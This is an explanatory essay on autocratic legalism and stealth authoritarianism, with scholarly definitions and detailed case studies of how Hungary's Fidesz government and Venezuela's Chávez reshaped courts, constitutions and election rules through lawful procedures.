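# Autocratic legalism and stealth authoritarianism: taking power by lawful means, and what the equivalent would be for an AI

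## What do "autocratic legalism" and "stealth authoritarianism" mean?

In autocratic legalism, an elected leader uses his electoral mandate and changes to the law to dismantle the checks on his power. These checks are the courts, parliaments, election bodies, prosecutors, auditors and media that can limit or expose the executive. After winning a real election, he amends the constitution, enlarges a court, rewrites the election rules or has a rival prosecuted, following the legal procedure each time. Stealth authoritarianism is a related idea that emphasizes the anti-democratic use of legal mechanisms that also exist in well-regarded democracies, such as libel suits and tax prosecutions. Legal scholars developed both ideas in the 2010s, with Hungary, Venezuela, Turkey, Poland and Russia as the usual cases.

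### Coups and slow change

A coup is the familiar way for a democracy to end. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo defines coups as illegal attempts by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. A coup breaks the constitution at one moment, and anyone can see the break without legal training, as when the Thai army suspended the constitution in May 2014.

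Coups against democracies have become rarer. Bermeo found that their probability fell to a thirty-year low after 1995, and that successful ones had almost vanished by the early 2000s, with a slight rise afterwards. Democracies still decay, but mostly in other ways. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) cites a count by Gero Erdmann of fifty-two cases of democratic backsliding over thirty years. Only five went from democracy to authoritarian rule.

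In many of the others, an elected government changed the rules piece by piece. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement, in which an elected executive gradually weakens the institutions that check it. It has no obvious date. A government might replace the election commission one year, shorten the terms of senior judges the next, and redraw the constituencies the year after, with parliament voting for each change.

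How much a government can change through parliamentary votes alone depends a good deal on the constitutional majority, the share of votes needed to amend the constitution, often two thirds of parliament. This threshold is high so that one party cannot rewrite the rules by itself. But an electoral system can turn a modest lead in votes into a very large lead in seats, and a party that reaches the threshold on its own can change any law it likes, sometimes including the law that sets the threshold.

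Court packing, the other recurring device, means gaining control of a court by adding seats, forcing out judges or changing how judges are chosen. All three methods can also be used for legitimate reasons. Courts sometimes need more judges because they are overloaded, and governments sometimes change retirement ages for reasons unrelated to who is about to retire.

### Legality and constitutionalism

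Every step of this kind can satisfy one test of good law and fail another. A law passes the test of legality if the competent body passed it in the proper way, whatever its content. Constitutionalism also requires the law to respect limits on power that a temporary majority may not remove. If a parliament votes to cancel the next election, by the correct majority and after the correct number of readings, the vote may be legal, but it ends constitutional government. A vote to hold the election on time, under a commission that the ruling party controls, is a milder case of the same problem and much harder to argue about.

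Kim Lane Scheppele, the legal scholar who gave autocratic legalism its current meaning in 2018, built the idea on this gap. The normal remedy for a law that passes the first test but fails the second is for a constitutional court to strike it down. Scheppele points out that this is one reason some of these leaders target the constitutional court so early.

A leader who has just won a majority can argue that voters chose him but not the judges, and that most of them never voted on the constitution. The argument has some force, because democracy and constitutional limits are in tension. Scheppele answers that the limits exist to protect the next majority as well as this one, so whoever wins an election may govern but may not use the win to make the next election unwinnable for others. She accepts that the limits can change if very large majorities support the change over a sustained period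 and respect the people who disagree.

Her account sets no threshold for size or duration, and it would be hard to set one because sound constitutional democracies are built so differently. In Britain, Parliament has traditionally had the last word against the courts, while in the United States the courts can overrule Congress. So anyone with access to the parliamentary record can check legality, but assessing constitutionalism requires judging a whole system, and people can disagree about it in good faith.

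### Four definitions

The scholars who named these practices were looking at overlapping events, but each drew the boundary in a different place.

Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, uses the title term to mean the use of constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state significantly less democratic. His cases include Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela, and he sees amendment and replacement as the successors to the coup, which had fallen out of favour. The resulting regimes still hold elections and are not fully authoritarian, but their rulers are very hard to dislodge. Landau thinks the standard defences are either difficult to use against the problem or easy to get round. These include militant democracy, the German doctrine that lets a state act against parties that would destroy democracy, and the doctrine that a court may strike down a constitutional amendment as itself unconstitutional.

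Dixon and Landau (2022), in *Healing Liberal Democracies*, later widened the idea of abusive constitutional change to include ordinary statutes, executive policy, the neglect of unwritten conventions, and court rulings. A change is abusive if it damages a "minimum core" of democracy: free and fair multiparty elections, political rights, and basic checks and balances. They say that a would-be authoritarian with a large legislative majority tends to amend the constitution and pass laws, while one with a small majority relies on executive policy and on bending conventions. Hungary's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and replaced the constitution. Poland's ruling party never had enough votes for that, so it remade the judiciary by passing ordinary laws and disregarding informal norms.

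*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) deals mainly with ordinary laws on libel, elections, tax and surveillance rather than with constitutions. Varol counts a legal mechanism as stealth authoritarian if it also exists in regimes with good democratic credentials and incumbents use it for anti-democratic ends. His working definition of "anti-democratic" is eroding partisan alternation, the cycling of power among more than one party. Stealth authoritarianism makes the incumbent harder to unseat, until power may fail to change hands even when voters have changed their minds. Varol concedes that alternation is an imperfect sign of democracy, since a party may stay in office for decades because people like it, and Iran has had real turnover between presidents without being a democracy.

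For Varol, lawfulness alone does not make a practice stealthy. The method has to look like something a respectable democracy does. He classes court packing, and amending or replacing a constitution to remove checks, as *transparently* authoritarian methods, along with censorship and vote fraud. Singapore's government once ended judicial review after judges had moved to expand individual rights, and Varol treats this as an example of open control even though the government followed constitutional procedures. On his view, writing a new constitution for one's own party, the most sweeping act of abusive constitutionalism, is hardly stealth.

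Scheppele's autocratic legalism requires two things that Varol's concept does not: an electoral mandate, and new law made under it. A military ruler can practise stealth authoritarianism by suing journalists under an old statute, but he cannot be an autocratic legalist because nobody elected him. (Javier Corrales had used the phrase "autocratic legalism" three years earlier to describe the use, abuse and non-use of law in Venezuela.) Scheppele's warning sign is a concerted and sustained attack by a democratically elected leader on the institutions whose job is to check him. A leader whom voters or courts stop in time still counts, because the concept depends on his aim rather than his success. This makes it useful as an early warning, but it also requires the observer to judge a leader's ambitions before the results are in.

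Huq and Ginsburg sort cases by speed and extent. Authoritarian reversion is a rapid and near-complete collapse into authoritarian rule, usually through a coup or the misuse of emergency powers. Constitutional retrogression is a slow decay in competitive elections, the rights of speech and association, and the rule of law, by which they mean the stability and integrity of law and legal institutions. All three must deteriorate substantially and at roughly the same time. Each change may be innocuous or even justified on its own, and only the cumulative effect amounts to retrogression.

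In their examples, reversion can use legal means and retrogression can involve breaking the law. They count Germany's slide into dictatorship in the early 1930s as a reversion, though it ran through the emergency article of the country's own constitution. They consider the best American example of retrogression to be the end of Reconstruction in the South after the Civil War, when white rule returned, black citizens lost their place in politics, and the people responsible violently flouted the law. Retrogression today usually takes a legal form, as in Hungary and Poland.

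### Rule by law, hardball and reform

Autocrats have always used law. The older pattern is rule by law, in which a ruler governs others through legal commands without accepting any legal limit on himself. Varol argues that the text of such laws makes their authoritarian purpose obvious. Saudi Arabia's basic law of 1992 requires the media to use civil and polite language, and the Soviet constitution of 1918 provided for stripping people of privileges they might use against the socialist revolution. The laws Varol has in mind can't be recognized this way, because Canada or Italy might have laws with much the same text.

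Constitutional hardball is more closely related to these ideas and harder to distinguish from them. The term comes from Tushnet's *Constitutional Hardball* (2004). It describes a move that is defensible under standard constitutional doctrine, though sometimes only barely, but conflicts with the settled understandings beneath the written rules. The stakes must also be extremely high, namely control of the national government. Pozen (2019) records an extension he made with Joseph Fishkin, under which a manoeuvre can also be hardball when it strains constitutional conventions for partisan ends. American government shutdowns are a stock example. Congress may lawfully refuse to pass a spending bill, but using the refusal to extract concessions from a president strains convention.

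Neither hardball nor autocratic legalism needs to break a written rule, but they differ in what the losing side can do afterwards. A party that loses a shutdown fight can win the next election and use the same tactic, while a party that faces a captured election commission and a captured court may not get the chance. Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, tries to draw the line with a baseball metaphor. Hardball is rough but legitimate, while "beanball", a pitch thrown at the batter's head, stands for fundamentally antidemocratic tactics such as extreme gerrymandering (drawing districts to favour one party) and laws that make voting harder for targeted groups. The distinction is a good one, but the metaphor is imperfect. A beanball breaks the written rules of baseball and gets the pitcher ejected, whereas an extreme gerrymander may break no rule that any court will enforce.

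People also use the label to attack their political opponents. Shugerman's examples of beanball are by Republicans, and he was replying to David Bernstein, who had offered a longer list of hardball by Democrats. Bateman argues in *Democracy-Reinforcing Hardball* that some hardball can protect democratic values.

Ordinary reform can also be sweeping, partisan and lawful. Huq and Ginsburg test their definition on a hard case, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Roosevelt broke the unwritten rule that presidents serve two terms. He tried to pack the Supreme Court, which they call a low point for the rule of law in the United States. His programmes also gave large groups of voters a reason to keep supporting his party. They still conclude that the New Deal was not retrogression, because the government did not block rival parties or narrow the right to vote, and there was no notable loss of free speech.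 They distinguish entrenching a party by giving people benefits, as the New Deal did, from entrenching it by removing its competitors.

They admit that others may judge the case differently and that their concept has blurred edges. This doesn't bother them, because "heap" and "bald" are vague words too, and still useful. That is a fair philosophical point, but it is less help to a court or an election monitor that has to decide whether a government fits the concept at a given time.

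### Why leaders turned to legal means

Open repression is quicker than legal methods. A ruler can shut a newspaper in an afternoon, whereas a libel suit against it may take years. Varol uses rational-choice theory to explain why rulers would choose the slower way. The theory treats politicians as self-interested actors who weigh benefits against drawbacks and try to anticipate how others will react. He assumes that politicians want above all to stay in office, and argues that the drawbacks of open repression grew after the Cold War.

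Some of the new pressure against openly authoritarian rule came from abroad. By 1998 the United States had democracy-promotion programmes in more than 100 countries. The Organization of American States and the African Union adopted democracy clauses that let them suspend a member after an unconstitutional interruption of democratic rule. By the late 1990s nearly 78 per cent of the conditions that international financial institutions attached to their loans concerned legal reform and the rule of law. Pressure also came from home. Protests brought down governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, and Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, and rulers elsewhere could conclude that visible repression gives the opposition a cause.

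Lawful methods avoided much of this punishment because outsiders were working from checklists. A checklist catches a cancelled election but does badly with a government that holds the election on schedule and changes the conditions around it. Polity, a dataset that rates regimes from minus 10 to plus 10, still gave Hungary a 10 and Turkey a 9 when Varol was writing. He concludes that democracy promotion helped to produce the stealth authoritarianism it failed to detect. By punishing crude methods and certifying governments that avoided them, it taught rulers which methods to use.

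By the same reasoning, some regimes will not bother with stealth. Looking like a democracy does little for a Gulf monarchy that bases its claim to rule on religion and descent, or for a junta that rules by force. Stealth is most useful to regimes between democracy and dictatorship, which need some popular consent and foreign goodwill, and to those that depend on foreign investors, who want courts they can trust.

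Varol's argument is persuasive as an account of motives but weaker as a tested theory. His main statistic is the fall in the share of countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "not free", from 46 per cent in 1972 to 24 per cent in 2012. That fits his argument, but it would fit equally well if many dictatorships had simply become democracies. He can also attribute a regime's failure to behave as predicted to poor information, habit or irrationality, so few observations could count against his theory.

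Scheppele explains the attraction of law with less emphasis on calculation. She adapts the old maxim that hypocrisy is the tribute vice pays to virtue. If people did not regard properly made law as legitimate, no autocrat would bother to make it properly. On this account, the autocrat borrows authority from the constitutional tradition he is dismantling, and his care over procedure is evidence of how much that tradition still matters to the public. Varol's ruler mostly wants to avoid penalties, while Scheppele's wants the public to believe he has the right to do what he is doing.

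Varol adds that the hypocrisy has some value, because a journalist is better off being sued for libel than tortured, and rulers who keep up democratic forms sometimes leave room for democracy to grow later. Scheppele, looking at the oldest cases in 2018, was less hopeful. The pretence seemed to last a little over a decade. By then Russia and Venezuela had, in her judgement, stopped being democracies altogether, and the force behind their legal forms was plain to see.

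## How did Hungary's government remake the state by lawful votes?

Viktor Orbán, who leads the conservative party Fidesz, became prime minister of Hungary in 2010 with enough seats in parliament to change any law, including the constitution. His government kept to legal forms for sixteen years, until Fidesz lost an election in April 2026 and left office. Scheppele, in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, compared Orbán with leaders in Brazil, South Africa, India and the United States and found that only he had used formal legality at every step to prevent a change of government.

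### The majority of 2010

Hungary's parliament had one chamber and could amend the constitution with a single vote by two thirds of its members. The electoral system gave the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. Scheppele (2022), in *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, traces that system to the round-table talks of 1989, whose participants had not seen a multiparty election in nearly fifty years and could not tell which rules would suit them. In the first election, in 1990, the leading party won 43 per cent of the seats with 25 per cent of the vote.

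The danger in this combination first appeared in 1994. The Socialists won 54 per cent of the seats on 33 per cent of the vote, and with their Liberal partners they controlled 72 per cent of parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution by themselves. To calm people who feared they would, the coalition added a clause under which a wholly new constitution needed the approval of four fifths of parliament. But the four-fifths rule didn't apply to deleting the clause itself, so a later two-thirds majority could remove it.

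Fidesz won such a majority in April 2010. The Socialists had been in power during a financial collapse, and a leaked recording had revealed that their leader had lied to voters about the public finances. In what Scheppele calls Hungary's last free and fair election, Fidesz took 53 per cent of the vote, which gave it 68 per cent of the seats under the election rules then in force. Parliament amended the constitution twelve times in the following year, and one of the early amendments deleted the four-fifths clause.

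### The Constitutional Court

In a parliamentary system with one chamber, the courts are the main check on the government. Hungary's Constitutional Court could strike down laws, and the government began remaking the state with that court.

Under the old rules, each party in parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated constitutional judges, so candidates needed support from several parties before parliament could elect them by a two-thirds vote. In the summer of 2010, parliament began allocating the committee's seats in proportion to party size. The change could be defended on democratic grounds, since parliamentary committees usually reflect the makeup of parliament. It also let Fidesz nominate and elect judges without any other party's support.

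That autumn the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees. Parliament passed the tax again and amended the constitution so that the court could no longer review laws on taxes or the budget unless they infringed one of a few listed rights, such as human dignity or freedom of religion. The government cited the state of the public finances, which were dire. The new constitution kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income. The restriction stayed in force throughout Orbán's time in office because debt never fell below that level.

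In 2011 parliament raised the number of constitutional judges from eleven to fifteen, then extended their terms from nine years to twelve. It also gave individuals a new right to complain to the court when a law or judgment violated their own constitutional rights. This was bound to bring in many more cases, so observers who suspected court packing had to concede that the stated reason for adding judges made sense.

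Until 2012 anyone in Hungary could ask the Constitutional Court to review any law, whether or not it affected them. After that, only the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament could request this general review. The opposition was split between the left and the far-right party Jobbik, and neither had a quarter of the seats.

Judges chosen by Fidesz took about three years to gain control of the court, and meanwhile it continued to annul some of the government's laws. In 2013 parliament responded with the Fourth Amendment to the new constitution. The amendment wrote the content of several annulled provisions into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. The court could still check whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, which tests an amendment's legality but not its constitutionalism.

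### A constitution that only two thirds could change

The government had a respectable reason to want a new constitution. The existing text was formally a heavily amended version of the Communist constitution of 1949, and its preamble described it as provisional. Orbán also argued that the election was a "revolution at the voting booths" that gave him a mandate for sweeping change (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*).

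Fidesz drafted the new constitution behind closed doors. Parliament debated it for nine days in the spring of 2011, and the governing parties passed it with only their own votes and no referendum. It took effect on 1 January 2012 as the Fundamental Law.

Much of its effect came through cardinal laws, which parliament can pass or change only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. Hungary already had such laws before 2010, and a good argument for them is that the basic rules of politics should not change with every government. In their *Joint Opinion on the Act on the Elections of Members of Parliament* (2012), the Venice Commission (the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law) and OSCE/ODIHR (the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) accepted that argument for the fundamentals of the election law. But they found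 the number of cardinal laws in the new constitution unusually high, and they repeated the Commission's earlier warning that when such laws also fix detailed rules, "the principle of democracy itself is at risk."

A later government with 55 per cent of the seats can pass a budget and appoint ministers, but it cannot change any cardinal law unless its rivals agree. By 2026, about sixty laws on the key institutions of the state had this protection, according to Pieńkowski (2026), in *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*. Fidesz nearly always had the votes to rewrite them.

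### Judges, auditors and the budget

The Fundamental Law and the acts that followed it also lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, the general pension age. The government said that judges should follow the same pension rules as everybody else. The change also made court packing possible, because Hungarian judges rise by seniority and those over 62 held a disproportionate share of the posts running the courts. Their departure opened up nearly half of the presidencies of the lower courts. Parliament elected the head of a new National Judicial Office for nine years, and that office had the main say in who replaced them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the retirement rule in November 2012.

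For the senior posts that supervise the government, parliament instead made terms longer. The standard justification is that a central banker or auditor who will outlast the current government has less reason to please it, and Germany's constitutional judges also serve for twelve years. But this assumes that more than one party has a say in the appointment. When one party fills all the posts, long terms keep its appointees in office even if it loses the next election.

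Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, lists when senior officials' terms were due to end as of Fidesz's loss of power. The head of the State Audit Office had a term until 2034, the governor of the central bank until 2031, and the presidents of the Supreme Court and the media regulator until 2030. Only five of the fifteen constitutional judges were due to leave within four years. The Constitutional Court's president, Péter Polt, was a founding member of Fidesz and served as prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025. By Scheppele's account, he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle during those years. His new term was due to end in 2037.

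Zsolt András Varga was appointed president of Hungary's Supreme Court in 2021. He had not met the legal requirements for the job until parliament amended a set of laws in his favour. He then received wide powers to appoint the court's judges, and he could also decide which of them heard which case.

Scheppele considers one arrangement a deliberate trap. Under the Fundamental Law, parliament needs the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council to adopt a budget. If there is no budget by 31 March, the president may dissolve parliament and call an election. In 2026 the president and all three council members were appointees of the Orbán government. Two council members could therefore block the budget until the deadline passed, and the president could then call a new election.

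A council to guard against reckless budgets was reasonable in a country that had just come close to bankruptcy, though such councils rarely have a veto. It is hard to know whether the drafters planned the rest. The trap could not hurt Fidesz while it governed, because its allies controlled the council and the presidency.

### The election law

Parliament passed the new election law, Act CCIII of 2011, on 23 December. It cut the number of members from 386 to 199, which was popular because many Hungarians thought the old parliament too large and expensive. The old system had filled 176 seats from districts and the rest from party lists. The new one had 106 district seats and 93 list seats, so the share of seats decided in districts rose from about 46 per cent to 53.

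Nagy (2022) found that the government defended the reform by appealing to values and did not mention its interest in power. The procedure also avoided scrutiny. A parliamentary subcommittee met several times to prepare a reform but could not agree. Members of the governing parties then introduced the text as their own proposal rather than as a government bill, and parliament adopted it with little further discussion.

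Reducing the number of seats required a new map of districts, which Hungary needed anyway because the Constitutional Court had ruled in 2005 and again in 2010 that the old districts were too unequal. The government drew the new boundaries behind closed doors. The smallest districts had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, and the large ones tended to be in areas that voted for the left. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* cites a study of this map which found that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes, Fidesz would win ten more seats. Fidesz lost the 2006 election but would have won it under this map.

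A cardinal law also set the district boundaries, street by street. The Venice Commission and ODIHR advised against this in 2012, because populations move and needing a two-thirds vote to redraw the boundaries makes it hard to keep districts equal. Hungarian law obliges parliament to redraw a district whose number of voters differs from the average by more than 20 per cent. By 2018 some districts had passed that limit, and parliament did not act. In their *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation*, the two bodies noted that their earlier concern had "proved justified". In 2022 some districts were as much as 33 per cent off the average. The government, which had generally kept to the letter of the law, benefited here from an omission that its own law did not allow.

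The law also abolished the second round of voting in the districts. Previously, if no candidate won more than half the vote, the district voted again, and supporters of the weaker parties could unite behind whoever was best placed to beat the front-runner. Now whoever came first won. Many democracies, including Britain, elect members this way, and the Venice Commission and ODIHR classed the change as neutral. But it gave Fidesz a large advantage, because the party faced a socialist and liberal opposition on one side and Jobbik on the other.

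The opposition parties could avoid splitting the vote by agreeing on one candidate in each district. But a party that wanted its own national list had to run its own candidates, at first in 27 districts, so the parties could not stand aside for each other everywhere. Merging their lists raised the share of the national vote they needed to win list seats, from 5 per cent for a single party to 10 for two parties and 15 for three or more.

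### How winner compensation enlarges a lead

Many countries that elect legislators from both districts and party lists give votes for losing district candidates some weight in distributing list seats, because those votes would otherwise elect nobody. Hungary had done this since 1989 by adding each losing candidate's votes to a national pool for the candidate's party. The 2011 law kept this arrangement and added the winner's surplus, meaning every vote the winner received beyond the number needed to beat the runner-up by one. Hungarians call this addition winner compensation. Scheppele traces it to Silvio Berlusconi's Italy in slides for the Association of American Law Schools (2018).

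An invented country with ten districts and nine list seats, roughly Hungary's proportions, shows the effect. A party there needs 13 of the 19 seats for a two-thirds majority. Each district has 1,000 voters, of whom 440 vote for Party A, 310 for Party B and 250 for Party C, and they vote the same way on the list ballot. Party A wins all ten districts.

The winner needed 311 votes to beat Party B, so 129 of its 440 were surplus, or 1,290 over ten districts. The d'Hondt method, which Hungary uses, then allocates the nine list seats. It divides each party's total by one, two, three and so on, and gives the seats to the nine largest results.

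| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List votes | 4,400 | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| Total with losers' votes added | 4,400 | 6,200 | 5,000 |
| List seats on that total | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total with winner's surplus added as well | 5,690 | 6,200 | 5,000 |
| List seats on that total | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All seats, losers' votes only | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| All seats, with winner's surplus | 13 | 3 | 3 |

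Party A has 44 per cent of the vote in both cases. With compensation for losers alone, it holds 12 seats, a comfortable majority, but it still needs other parties' votes to amend the constitution. Counting its surplus votes as well gives it a thirteenth seat, enough to amend the constitution alone. The surplus is larger when the opposition is more evenly divided. If Parties B and C had 280 votes each instead of 310 and 250, Party A would have 159 surplus votes in each district.

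*Understanding the Hungarian electoral system*, a guide by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, gives the example of a candidate who wins a district by 20,000 votes to 15,000 and so adds 4,999 votes to their party's list total.

The example also shows why the rule is hard to condemn. If the country had no compensation and divided the nine list seats according to the list votes, Party A would get four of them and hold 14 seats, one more than under winner compensation. Such systems are common, and the Venice Commission and ODIHR mention them as one of the two more typical designs. So the Hungarian rule was harsher on the opposition than the rule it replaced, but milder than the rules in some other democracies. The 2012 opinion describes the winner's surplus in a footnote without singling it out for criticism, and concludes overall that the new law was "a good basis for the conduct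 of genuine and democratic parliamentary elections."

Winner compensation gave Fidesz six extra seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022. A two-thirds majority in Hungary's 199-seat parliament takes 133 seats, and Fidesz won exactly 133 in 2014 and 2018, and 135 in 2022. Without these extra seats, it would have had only a simple majority each time and would have needed other parties' votes to amend the constitution or the cardinal laws.

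### Changes after 2011

New voters made a smaller contribution. After 2010 parliament offered citizenship to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, many of whose ancestors had lost it when the borders moved after the First World War. The new constitution allowed them to vote. The Venice Commission and ODIHR welcomed votes for citizens abroad in principle. These voters choose only a party list, and at least 94 per cent chose Fidesz in each of the three elections from 2014 to 2022. Scheppele calculates that their votes gave Fidesz 1 to 2.5 seats each time, including the last seat it needed for a two-thirds majority in 2014 and 2018.

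Hungarian citizens abroad who have no address in Hungary may vote by post. Those who emigrated but kept an address there, many of whom oppose the government, have to travel to an embassy or consulate to vote.

Fidesz changed the rules again whenever the opposition found a way around them. In 2020, as the opposition parties moved towards a united front, parliament required a party to have candidates in 71 districts, up from 27, to run a national list. The change could be defended as a measure against sham parties formed to collect campaign subsidies, some with names confusingly close to those of real parties. It also left six opposition parties, ranging from the left to Jobbik, little choice but to run on a single list, although they agreed on very little.

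In 2021 parliament allowed people to register as voters at an address where they did not live. About 157,000 people voted away from their legal residence in 2022, and Scheppele thinks this alone may have kept many close districts in Fidesz's hands. That is hard to show, because the election office counted these ballots together with those of voters abroad. It is also a doubtful explanation for the result, because Fidesz led the national list vote by twenty points. She gives more convincing reasons for the opposition's defeat elsewhere in the same essay, including Orbán's handling of the war in Ukraine, his control of broadcasting, and the loss of Jobbik's voters, most of whom preferred Fidesz to an alliance with the left.

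The National Election Commission, which rules on campaign complaints, has seven members elected by a two-thirds vote of parliament for nine years, along with delegates from the parties. A 2022 amendment took the vote away from delegates of parties without a parliamentary group. The rule later applied to Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, a lawyer who had spent two decades inside Fidesz and became publicly known only in 2024. Tisza led most polls in 2025 but had no parliamentary group, so its delegate could attend the commission's meetings but not vote. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that the delegate had to insist on the right even to propose changes to draft decisions.

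Parliament also redrew the districts in 2024, changing more than a third of them. Budapest lost two seats and the surrounding county gained two. The old boundaries were badly out of date and needed redrawing, but no independent body took part. ODIHR found that 20 of the 106 districts were still more than 10 per cent off the average, the worst by 22 per cent.

### Five elections

The vote shares below are shares of the list vote. The 2010 to 2022 figures come from *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, and the 2026 figures come from Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026).

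| Election | Largest party | Share of votes | Share of seats | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | Fidesz | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% | 22 points |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% | 18 points |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 14 points |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% | 18 points |

In 2010 and 2022 Fidesz won nearly the same share of the vote and of the seats, although the election rules had changed completely in between. The new rules made a difference in 2014 and 2018, when support for Fidesz had fallen. According to Scheppele's analysis on Verfassungsblog (2014), the party lost 21 per cent of its domestic voters between 2010 and 2014. It still kept its two-thirds majority in parliament. A party could now hold that majority with 45 per cent of the vote if the opponents who shared the other 55 per cent could not unite.

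The election rules gave Fidesz its constitutional majority in those years, and with it the ability to keep changing the rules. They did not decide who governed, because Fidesz was far ahead of every other party each time, and the left and the far right were very unlikely to form a government together.

As Sadurski points out, the 2026 result was close to that of 2022 with the parties swapped. Tisza won 141 seats, and Fidesz got 26 per cent of the seats for almost 39 per cent of the vote. Fidesz's own reforms had magnified its defeat, though perhaps not decisively. The weekly HVG, as summarised by Ground News (2026), calculated that Tisza would have reached two thirds of the seats even without winner compensation. According to an analysis published by Verfassungsblog (2026), the system would still have favoured the winner without the changes made since 2010, but less strongly.

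Hungary's electoral rules could reward whoever came first and still be unfair. In *Who Does the Mixed Electoral System Benefit?*, Horváth and Tanács-Mandák distinguish the 2011 changes that helped whichever party was largest, such as winner compensation and the single round of voting, from those that helped Fidesz in particular. The clearest candidates for the second group are the district boundaries and the unequal treatment of voters abroad. Before the 2026 election, the Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) estimated the advantage specific to Fidesz. In its simulations, Tisza needed a national lead of about three points to win a majority of seats, while Fidesz could win one with a near tie or even slightly fewer votes.

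Tisza led by nearly fifteen points, so a three-point handicap hardly mattered, though it would matter a great deal in a close election. The 2026 result is therefore poor evidence that the system was fair, but it does show that the system could be beaten, which many people had come to doubt. In 2022 Scheppele wrote that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. After Orbán's defeat, *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) described the system as having a tipping point, where any party that won enough of the countryside would collect the bonus seats that had always gone to Fidesz. Magyar spent two years campaigning in villages, sometimes visiting six or eight in a day.

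Even the rules that named no party were partisan in their timing, because they rewarded the largest party and in 2011 Fidesz was the only large one in Hungary. They would favour Fidesz until another party overtook it. In November 2023 the far-right party Mi Hazánk proposed a proportional system on the German model, and Fidesz voted it down, presumably because it expected to come first again. Tamás Horváth (2026), in *Had Fidesz Passed Mi Hazánk's 2023 Proposal*, estimates from an early count that Tisza would have won about 105 seats under that system, a narrow majority. His outlet sympathises with Mi Hazánk, but the figure is roughly a proportional share of the 199 seats for a party with 53 per cent of the vote.

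By November 2026 Tisza was planning to abolish winner compensation, according to Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026). It could do so only because its victory had been so large. If it had won by five points, it would probably have formed a government without a constitutional majority, and it would have needed Fidesz's consent to change the district boundaries or the long terms of Orbán's appointees.

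## How did referendums and constituent assemblies serve the same end in Venezuela and Turkey?

Viktor Orbán could rewrite Hungary's constitution because his party held two thirds of parliament. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey lacked the seats for that, so each took constitutional change to the voters. Few procedures are more democratic than a referendum, and courts hesitate to overrule one. But the government usually writes the question, and voters can only answer yes or no.

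### An assembly that the constitution did not mention

Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56.2 per cent of the vote. He had promised a constituent assembly, an elected body that writes a new constitution. *Winds of Change* (Soto, Meucci and Sánchez Urribarrí, 2021) traces the idea to intellectuals and civic groups who had called for such an assembly since the early 1990s, when Congress failed to reform a state that many Venezuelans considered corrupt and unresponsive.

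Chávez's opponents controlled Congress, and the 1961 constitution did not provide for its own replacement by an assembly. He relied on the theory of constituent power, which holds that a people that makes a constitution keeps the right to replace it, whatever its text requires. In January 1999 the Supreme Court accepted enough of this theory to let him hold a referendum on calling an assembly.

Landau (2012), in *The Importance of Constitution-Making*, points out that constitutions contain rules for amendment but hardly ever for replacement. Colombia, Ecuador and Bolivia, like Venezuela, replaced theirs through assemblies that the old text did not mention. Once a court holds that the people may act outside the constitution, domestic law puts no limit on what the assembly may do.

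Chávez called the referendum on a constituent assembly by decree on the day he took office. In April 1999 about 88 per cent of voters approved the assembly and about 82 per cent approved the president's rules for electing it, though fewer than 40 per cent of the electorate took part. In July his candidates won 62.1 per cent of the vote and 124 of the 131 seats. A proportional system would have given them about 81. Under the president's rules, people voted for individual candidates, supposedly to reduce the role of parties. Chávez's coalition gave its supporters lists of names to copy, so their votes went to a single slate, while opposition voters split theirs among many candidates.

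The assembly then claimed authority over every other institution. In August it declared an emergency in the judiciary, closed Congress and replaced it with a commission it chose. Most of the Supreme Court's judges cooperated. The court's view was that the assembly stood above the 1961 constitution and could dissolve or reorganise the existing branches of government. The assembly wrote the new constitution in about three months and released the final text two days before the referendum of 15 December, in which about 72 per cent of voters approved it.

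This breached the 1961 constitution, which had no provision for the assembly that shut the elected Congress. But Chávez had a popular vote on his side, and the court that could have declared a breach had already ruled in his favor.

### Use, abuse and non-use

In *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (Corrales 2015), the political scientist Javier Corrales divides what followed into three practices: the use, abuse and non-use of law. Use means passing measures, by the correct procedure, that strengthen the executive at the expense of everyone else. Abuse means enforcing laws selectively. Non-use means failing to apply them, and it includes plain illegality.

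The enabling laws are an example of use. Such a law lets the president legislate by decree for a fixed period, and under the 1999 constitution it needs the votes of three fifths of the National Assembly. Corrales counts four under Chávez and one under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, by early 2015. The assembly passed the December 2010 law a few weeks before its term ended. In the next assembly the government would have 98 of 165 seats, one short of three fifths. The law gave Chávez decree powers for eighteen months, so he did not need the new assembly to legislate during that time.

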